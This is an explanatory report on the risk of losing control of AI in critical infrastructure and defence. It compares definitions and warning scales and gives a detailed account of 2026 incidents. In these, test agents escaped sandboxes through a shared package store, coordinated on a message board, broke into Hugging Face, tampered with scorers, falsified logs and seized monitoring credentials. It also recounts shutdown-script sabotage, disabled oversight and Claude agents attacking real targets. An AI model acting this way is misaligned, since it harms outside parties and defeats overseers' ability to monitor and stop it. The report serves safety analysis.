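# Near-term loss of control of advanced AI in critical infrastructure and defence

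## What it means to lose control of an AI system

Loss of control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that the people responsible for it can no longer prevent, stop or reverse what it does in time to avert serious harm. The concern dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that AI developers should report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk.

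The stakes are highest in critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm a society (electricity, water, transport, telecommunications, cloud computing), and in defence, where armed forces may use AI for intelligence, targeting or command. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, into both areas within a few years. Many of these models now work as AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out through software tools with little or no step-by-step human direction. "Near term" is used loosely in this debate, and here it means roughly three years, to the end of 2029. Nobody can rule out that Good's machine will be built by then, but much less capable systems can also go wrong in many ways.

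### The control loop

Engineers picture control as a loop. In a pumping station that keeps a water tower full, a sensor measures the water level. A controller, a small industrial computer, compares the reading with the level the utility wants and determines whether the pump should run. An actuator, here the switch on the pump's motor, then turns the pump on or off. The water level changes, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. A human supervisor oversees the loop on a screen in a control room, sets the target level and can stop the pump by hand. The computers and controllers that run physical equipment like this are called operational technology.

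An AI system can enter this loop at almost any point. It can interpret the readings, choose the target, issue the commands, or monitor the process in place of the supervisor. An agent that manages a company's servers has the same kind of loop, with system logs as its sensor, the language model as its controller and software tools as its actuators. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines control similarly, as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, "often in a feedback loop". Control in this sense is an activity, and it ends when people can no longer do their part of the monitoring and intervening.

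Sometimes the supervisor does not see what is happening, as when the gauge in the water tower sticks and the screen shows a full tower while the real one drains. With AI, the false picture can come from the supervised system itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Because the instruction was extreme, the tests are better evidence of what models can do than of what they usually do.

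A supervisor may also see everything a system does but understand too little of it. An engineer can check a simple pump controller against its written rule, but a language model has no such rule, and its explanation of its own reasons may be wrong. Checking becomes harder still when AI does it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety tests, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight.

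A supervisor may also see and understand a fault but be unable to act in time. The damage may take only ten seconds, when the phone call needed to stop it takes ten minutes. The utility may already have removed the manual switch, or let go the last person who knew how to run the station by hand. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), points out that AI systems work faster than people can respond, which may leave too little time between detection and harm.

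The stop command can also fail. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by the research group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, allowing it to continue its task. When the experimenters stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, sabotage became rarer, but some models still did it. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain some of the result, but probably not all of it. The off switch was also software that the model could edit, whereas a model could not edit a circuit breaker it had no connection to.

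### Where the definitions part ways

Policymakers and researchers define loss of control differently, and would classify the same event in different ways as a result. The most important definitions are in the *International AI Safety Report*, the *Singapore Consensus*, the paper by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the European code, and a US bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

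| Who defines it | What counts | Must recovery be impossible? | Is high intelligence necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Clare and colleagues | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | No; "extremely costly" is enough | No fixed level, but far greater capabilities than systems had in early 2026 |
| Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues | Advanced AI systems operate outside human control | Nearly; "no clear path to regaining control" | Only "advanced" |
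| Hawley and Blumenthal | Any of seven kinds of behaviour, from disobeying an instruction to subverting shutdown | No | No |
| European code of practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | A system leaves its authorised limits and the operator cannot prevent, constrain or revert the outcome | The operator cannot undo it; others perhaps could | No |

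The larger disagreement is over recovery. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required that there be "no clear path" back to control. The 2026 edition also includes cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. The definition therefore now covers crises that a country could survive and eventually reverse, as it could most imaginable power grid failures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" the first branch of its taxonomy, because each calls for different preparation. If recovery would be impossible, the only useful preparation is to restrict beforehand what an AI system could attack.

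Over the same period, the definitions have put less emphasis on intelligence. In 2025 the Singapore group wrote of "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most cognitive work as well as a person), but by 2026 the reference to AGI was gone. Stix and colleagues quote an action plan that keeps the older usage and reserves the term loss of control for a system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This is the wrong test for a water utility, because a mediocre program can do serious damage if it runs the pumps and nobody can override it.

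Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has the broadest definition. It lists seven behaviours, including breaking an operator's rules, going beyond the intended scope and pursuing unintended goals, and any one is enough because the list is joined by "or". The last item is a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity", and the harm condition is most naturally read as applying to that item alone. On that reading, a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief would meet the definition. The bill also lists threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure as a separate kind of "adverse AI incident", so it would cover a blackout caused by an AI system without anyone having to decide whether control had been lost.

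Loss of control can also be active or passive, a distinction that applies across the table. It is active when an AI system undermines the people in charge, and passive when people come to rely on AI so heavily that their authority is only formal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues confine their chapter to the active kind, while the Singapore group includes both. Infrastructure and defence need a definition that includes both, because passive loss of control can happen without an AI system undermining anyone, and there is no obvious moment to raise an alarm.

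### Three degrees of harm

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 relevant scenarios, kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate the economic cost, and plotted each by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting the process it has already started. In infrastructure, halting the process can be harder. If a program has disconnected a transmission line and overloaded neighbouring lines, switching off the program does not relieve the overload.

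From this they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** is harm that people can contain easily. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator, with instructions only to find the cheapest option, bought the item without asking.
- **Bounded loss of control** is great harm that is hard but possible to contain. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People pull the machines offline, and recovery is slow.
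- **Strict loss of control** is permanent harm on the scale of human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was a Deviation, and Stix and colleagues conclude that Deviations should not count as loss of control, though some may be early warnings of it.

To mark the border between Deviation and bounded loss of control they borrowed a figure from the US government. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security led a Strategic National Risk Assessment, which set the economic losses at which an event becomes a national one. For a cyberattack on data the figure was $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Stix and colleagues convert costs to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

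score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

so that $550 trillion, their figure for the worst outcomes, scores 100. The border comes out at 62. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion and scores 71. Between those two numbers, where a serious regional failure of power or water might well fall, the literature has no scenario worked out in enough detail to price.

The scheme has two weaknesses. Stix and colleagues used a single cost estimate for both axes, so their graph cannot separate a short, severe event from a mild one that nobody can stop. They acknowledge this and leave such cases to later research. The second weakness, which matters more for infrastructure, is the choice of border. The same 2011 assessment set a much lower figure, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A grid failure that cost $500 million would be a national event by that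 standard but only a Deviation on Apollo's scale. For power and water, the lower figure looks like the better border.

### The same model in two jobs

Bengio, Clare and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: an AI system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement was soon outdated, because in July agents from OpenAI kept up a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for four and a half days. Researchers also disagree about which capabilities would suffice, and at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore advise officials to concentrate on where a system is deployed and what it can access, which they can already decide.

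They illustrate this with a military example, to which some invented details are added here for clarity. Suppose an army uses one language model to transcribe scans of old documents in an archive and, as part of a targeting system, to help choose what to strike. Each job together with its setting is a deployment context. Both settings are military, but only the targeting system is high-stakes.

The model's affordances are the tools and channels through which it can affect the world. In the archive, it has a folder of scans and a file to write in. In the targeting system, it has drone video, location data and a communication link to the people who fire the weapons. Its permissions are what it is authorised to do with them. For example, it may transcribe a document but not delete the original, or propose a target but not approve the strike. If it misreads one digit in the archive, a letter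 carries the wrong date until a historian notices. If it misreads one digit of a target's coordinates, people can die within minutes. Mistakes in the targeting system do more harm and leave less time to catch them, even though the model is no less reliable there.

The wiped database shows the difference between affordances and permissions. The agent's user had forbidden any change, so the agent had no permission to make one, but the prohibition was only a sentence in its instructions and it still had the access. Stix and colleagues recommend the security principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the access and authority that its task requires. They would refuse some deployments whatever the benefits, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. They also doubt that such restraint will last, because wider permissions make a system more useful, competitors will grant them,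 and a more capable future model might persuade its users to grant more.

### Misalignment, malfunction and misuse

An AI system can cause harm because it is misaligned, it malfunctions or someone misuses it. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In an experiment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and competently made its way to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot rather than collect the coin, and nobody had noticed because both aims led to the same place during training.

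In a malfunction, the system fails without pursuing an unintended aim. For example, users of two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, found that if they asked about a certain rare string of letters, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. (Stix and colleagues use the terms differently, counting misalignment as one kind of malfunction and calling the rest "pure malfunction".) Misuse is harm by a person who intends it. The categories can overlap, as when an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent that reads the page follows them. In a control room, any of the three may appear as a breaker opening when it should not, but the remedies have little in common. Misalignment calls for changes in training, a malfunction for a repair, and misuse for security measures and law enforcement.

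Stix and colleagues base their most ambitious argument on the first two. They reason that as AI systems gain capabilities, affordances and permissions, society will probably enter a "state of vulnerability", in which misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger some system to cause loss of control. Because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, they call every deployment from then on "a roll of the dice".

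The argument is stronger for the long run than for the next three years. If the chance of a disaster is *p* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that is about 3% over three years and 63% over a century. Stix and colleagues give no value for *p*, which would rise with capabilities and fall with better safeguards. Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe scenarios are.

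### People in the loop and on it

The usual safeguard is to keep a person involved. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, as when a grid operator confirms every switching order. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when an operator monitors automatic switching and can override it.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Someone who has to approve 300 proposals an hour has twelve seconds for each. After a few hundred good proposals, rejecting one starts to feel like a mistake. The record will still show that a human approved everything, so a procedure that looks strict can hide passive loss of control. Supervising from on the loop is also hard because the person must notice a rare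 fault after hours of normal operation, then act at the machine's pace. The system's permissions can also undermine either arrangement without anyone announcing the change. Stix and colleagues observe that an AI system with permission to run any code can act without its user's knowledge, and the human is then out of the loop in practice.

### A scale of warning levels

Because control may be lost gradually, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an approaching attack. They chose seven behaviours as indicators: scheming (secretly pursuing other goals while seeming to comply), manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended goal learned in training) and gradual drift in behaviour. Each documented case of one of these behaviours is an "indication", and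 the indications together determine a warning level.

| Level | What marks it |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Normal operation, with no indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency and sophistication |
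| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or active undermining of safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures do not work, and harm is spreading at scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to place the world on their scale in February 2026, but their evidence suggested a level above 1. They reported that all seven indicators had already appeared in production systems as well as in research.

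Six months later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigned Level 2 to three sets of incidents: the break-in at Hugging Face, intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models into three organisations during tests, and misconduct by agents in trials at the UK AI Security Institute. In the UK case, an agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The analysts found unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation in that case, and their table lists three indicators in a single case under Level 4. They had grounds for a lower rating, since the agent was taking part in a test, the maintainer refused the code and the UK institute found no resulting harm, but the rating rested more on their judgement than on the table.

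The labels for the Hugging Face break-in vary just as much. *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, called it "a loss-of-control incident". Hawley and Blumenthal's wording would cover it, because the agents went beyond their intended scope. On Apollo's scale it is a Deviation unless the damage turns out to exceed $1.4 billion. It falls outside the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* because Hugging Face contained the intrusion. So when an AI system fails in a power grid, a weapon or a command post, it matters both whether "loss of control" accurately describes what happened and whether that description helps the people in charge prevent the next failure. They might learn more from hearing about an open network connection, a faulty reading or an approval that nobody really gave.

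## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and ended it. OpenAI found out a week later that its agents were responsible.

Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's technical report and an account by three outside investigators, both published on August 26. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them into its offices for six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information and, as Fortune (2026) reported, it limited the dates they could examine.

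### A sandbox with a shared door

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. It may use only the flaw named in the task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because their flaws cannot be exploited.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products and gave some agents enough computing budget to work for days. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access and no link to other agents. The agents got the standard software packages they needed from Artifactory, an internal package store. They all used the same store, and it could reach the internet to fetch packages, so their isolation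 depended on the store being secure.

### Warnings from May onwards

Other agents had found this weakness two months earlier. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, but happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note in the store for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the store, and a team inside OpenAI had seen some of this activity.

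On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down. Investigators then discovered that agents had made themselves its administrators. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also wiped the messages, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response still did not know about the message board and what it meant.

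The instruments worked, and at least two groups of employees had seen the problem, but the people who could have kept the tests switched off did not learn of it. While these routes were open, OpenAI was training the model that would do most of the hacking. It later found that some training tasks had rewarded the model for getting around its environment, and that this behaviour had increased over one training run.

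### The break-in

By July 8, agents were online again by a different route. That evening, one of them concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same store, and posted a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing on the new board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files there by July 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product.

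The agents shared out the work and soon learned how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking anything. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a check for whether the agent used the intended flaw, and they expected to fail that check. Much of the activity on the board then went into finding ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so none of this, including the attack on Hugging Face, raised the agents' scores.

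On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined. About 700 eventually took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. The agents ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials for databases and the company's internal messaging. They went from access to a single server to administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

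At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but do not know. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. On July 16 it announced, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion "end to end". On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

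### What the agents were after

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer, usually in how it worked, 89 showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Interest in the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and interest in solutions for about 30%. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on stealing solutions, though it also describes the agents' fixation on the scorer. With either motive, the agents were trying to pass the test by means that its designers had ruled out, which is misalignment in the ordinary sense.

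These figures may be inaccurate. The investigators had more text than people could read, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify it, and did not have time to check the results closely. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

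One of OpenAI's agents wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Some agents declined to take part. One hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Across all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, three to six agents considered alerting a person, but none did, and one noted that there was no user to tell.

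The agents also falsified some of their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, the log showed a different command from the one the computer ran, or an output the command had not produced. The cases investigators found were small experiments, and the purpose was to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. But anyone reconstructing an accident from such a log would still be working from a false record.

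### July 19: OpenAI's own computers

By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems. On July 13 they regained administrator rights over the package store. On July 19, agents in one test used a recently published flaw to take over the machine running their software. In another test, agents based on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to become administrators again. Agents then gained control of a cluster of research computers. They read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

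That tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Much of the damage happened in the five and a half hours between. The agents read the passwords and keys, took over the underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent captured its flag by the intended method.

The alert also led OpenAI to its connection with Hugging Face. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where the agents had been storing files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI made its role public the next day. By July 23 staff had reported that every job using the experimental model's family was shut down, but they later found one more version, which they shut down on July 29. OpenAI could switch the models off throughout, but it took ten days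 to find everything that needed switching off.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In August it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it was preparing for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to TechSpot, and OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered the July tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from a monitor is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

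OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the monitors would detect other incidents, since OpenAI improved them with the July events in mind and the next incident may look different.

OpenAI has also barred high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, except for a cached service that some work needs. It is developing tools that use its own models to check the isolation regularly, and others that find and halt tests anywhere in the company. A quick way to halt tests would have helped on July 19, once somebody had decided to stop them, but it would not have helped Hugging Face because nobody at OpenAI knew that a test needed to be halted.

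### Claude attacks a software project

A week after OpenAI's alert, something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The developers' hacking filters were off, as they were at OpenAI, but AISI, unlike OpenAI, had deliberately left the internet connection open, so the agents did not have to escape.

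In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the one with the invented identities, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers beforehand, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and another person, who was suspicious of it, opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage.

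AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, much faster than OpenAI, but the misconduct had started three days before the alert. The alert came from general network security, since nobody was watching the exercise. AISI also found faults in its design of the exercise. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to think the exercise had no legitimate solution, and it had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even when it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

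When AISI published the report, the evidence was mixed, and AISI could not yet say when the agent had understood that its targets were real or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test.

Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents, all in hacking exercises from one outside supplier. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records. In a third, an internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it identified the accounts as real. The fourth dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search of the records had missed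 it.

Anthropic then rebuilt the Python case as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because this was true, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

### How serious the incidents were

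The Hugging Face break-in and the other events are Deviations on Apollo Research's scale, because people contained the harm and no known loss comes close to the threshold for bounded loss of control. Hugging Face replaced its credentials and OpenAI rebuilt its cluster.

That label fits the damage, but the scale does not measure how much control people had. During the Hugging Face break-in, the people responsible for the agents had no control in practice, because they did not know what was happening. The victim and an unexplained mass shutdown stopped the agents instead. On July 19, OpenAI's staff did know what was happening, and they stopped the agents within the day. I would still rank that event as more dangerous, because by then the agents held credentials for the tool meant to monitor them. At AISI, a slightly different judgement by one maintainer could have sent malicious code to everyone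 who used the project, and the institute described the margin in several cases as narrow.

### A tool that hit the wrong target?

A sceptic could reply that the incidents are failures of test design, because these companies built hacking tools, removed their safeguards, told them to attack something, and then found that they had attacked the wrong target. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company because of a shared name. Of the tasks that agents discussed on OpenAI's message board, 93% came from the 198 that its models had never solved. OpenAI also found that agents could be over a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Anthropic at first described its own incidents in a similar way, as closer to operational failures.

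Anthropic later withdrew that description. Its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. As the evidence became clearer, the model more often admitted that it might do harm but carried on anyway, until the evidence was beyond doubt. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. OpenAI's agents had even less excuse, because many of them had written down that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

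The tasks in the May incidents had nothing to do with hacking. The agent that first tried to break out through the package store had been asked to fill in a spreadsheet. On May 13, an agent looking for the protein file used somebody else's Hugging Face credential. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, found no button for it, and took over the machine to change the time.

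The objection explains why the July incidents were so severe, since the agents had the skills and the budget and the filters were missing, but it does not explain why the agents went past limits they had recognised. The hundredfold improvement is good news for ordinary products, but a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent had found the credentials that the others used.

### From a test to a control room

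The failed isolation is the part of the incident that is easiest to imagine at a power or water company. Utilities try to keep their operational technology away from the internet, but the equipment still needs software updates, and outside engineers may need remote access to repair it. Any server that provides these things connects to both the internal network and the outside, as the package store did. An AI agent inside the network with access to that server could use it to get out without permission.

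The single word "GO" matters more for defence, because a rule that nobody may fire without authorisation protects people only if the system can verify who is entitled to give it. OpenAI's agents accepted orders from one another. Late in the attack, some began signing their messages cryptographically, which proved which agent had sent an order but not that a person had approved it. A second AI agent might not have served as a check either, because most of the agents on the board were copies of one model, and nearly all of them joined the attack once it was under way.

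Late detection would also be worse in physical infrastructure. On July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to get from alert to shutdown, and had to rebuild some computers. If an agent had been opening and closing water valves for that long, shutting it down would not have brought back the water already released.

Other features of these incidents apply less well to a utility, which would buy a released product with its safeguards on and give it work such as forecasting demand rather than attacking software. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. OpenAI's agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they had been allowed to reason, and few companies would pay for days of reasoning on one problem. However, impossible tasks are common in ordinary work because files go missing and tools break, and faults like these were enough to cause what happened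 in May.

Armed forces are a harder case because a military hacking unit might want the kind of agent OpenAI was testing, one that is persistent, attacks on command and has no filter to stop it. Those features make the July test a poor model of a waterworks but a fairly good model of such a unit. The same goes for criminals and hostile states, which OpenAI expects to assemble such groups of agents deliberately.

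The agents never touched physical equipment. They worked on cloud servers, which can also be critical infrastructure, but owners can wipe a server and restore it from a copy, while a burned-out power transformer can take months to replace. To destroy a transformer, an agent would have to reach the control network and know how the equipment behaves. Nothing the agents did at Hugging Face required such knowledge.

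## Tests of AI attacks on power, water and industrial networks

Nobody can safely let an AI system attack a real power station or waterworks, so it is hard to find out what one could do. Researchers instead use substitutes, mainly cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack and defence. Britain's AISI builds some of the hardest ranges and instructs AI agents to break into them.

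A test like this measures capability, or what a system can do when it tries. Propensity is how often it would try without instructions. The chance that any one run of an agent ends in a successful attack is

P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt),

and a cyber range estimates only the last term, since every agent in it has orders to attack. In hostile hands the first term is close to one, because a person supplies the intention. For an agent doing ordinary work it may be tiny, but the number of runs then matters. An agent that attempts an attack once in a million runs, and runs a hundred million times a year, makes a hundred attempts.

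### Zero Energy, December 2026

On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and despite its name does not involve electricity. The agent has to gain administrative control of the network's research section. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI did not build in an attack route, so the agents had to find their own.

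GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, so AISI counts only completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The agents received only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

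The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The simulated computers had automatic protection, but no human or AI was responding to alarms. A setup error let the agents reach internal systems without breaking through the outer ones. The network was also small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked the latest security updates.

The absence of defenders probably matters most, since 15 hours is long enough for staff on watch to notice an intruder. But Hugging Face's defenders still needed about two days to lock the agents out. AISI also said that a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the models' results. Each run cost $168, so an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

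### Progress since April

When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, no model had completed either of the institute's two ranges at the time. The easier one, The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

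| Results published | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial) | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
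| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The ranges differ too much for their results to form a single trend, but GPT-5.6 Sol's results allow some comparison. By July it could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to the technology news site The Decoder, but it never solved Zero Energy. So Zero Energy is a harder test, and the two Astra models are well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was near the top in summer.

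AISI also estimates models' "time horizons" on shorter hacking tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about sixfold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours, that the test could barely measure their time horizons.

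The security company Irregular tests models by having them attack real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard challenges from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### A simulated industrial plant

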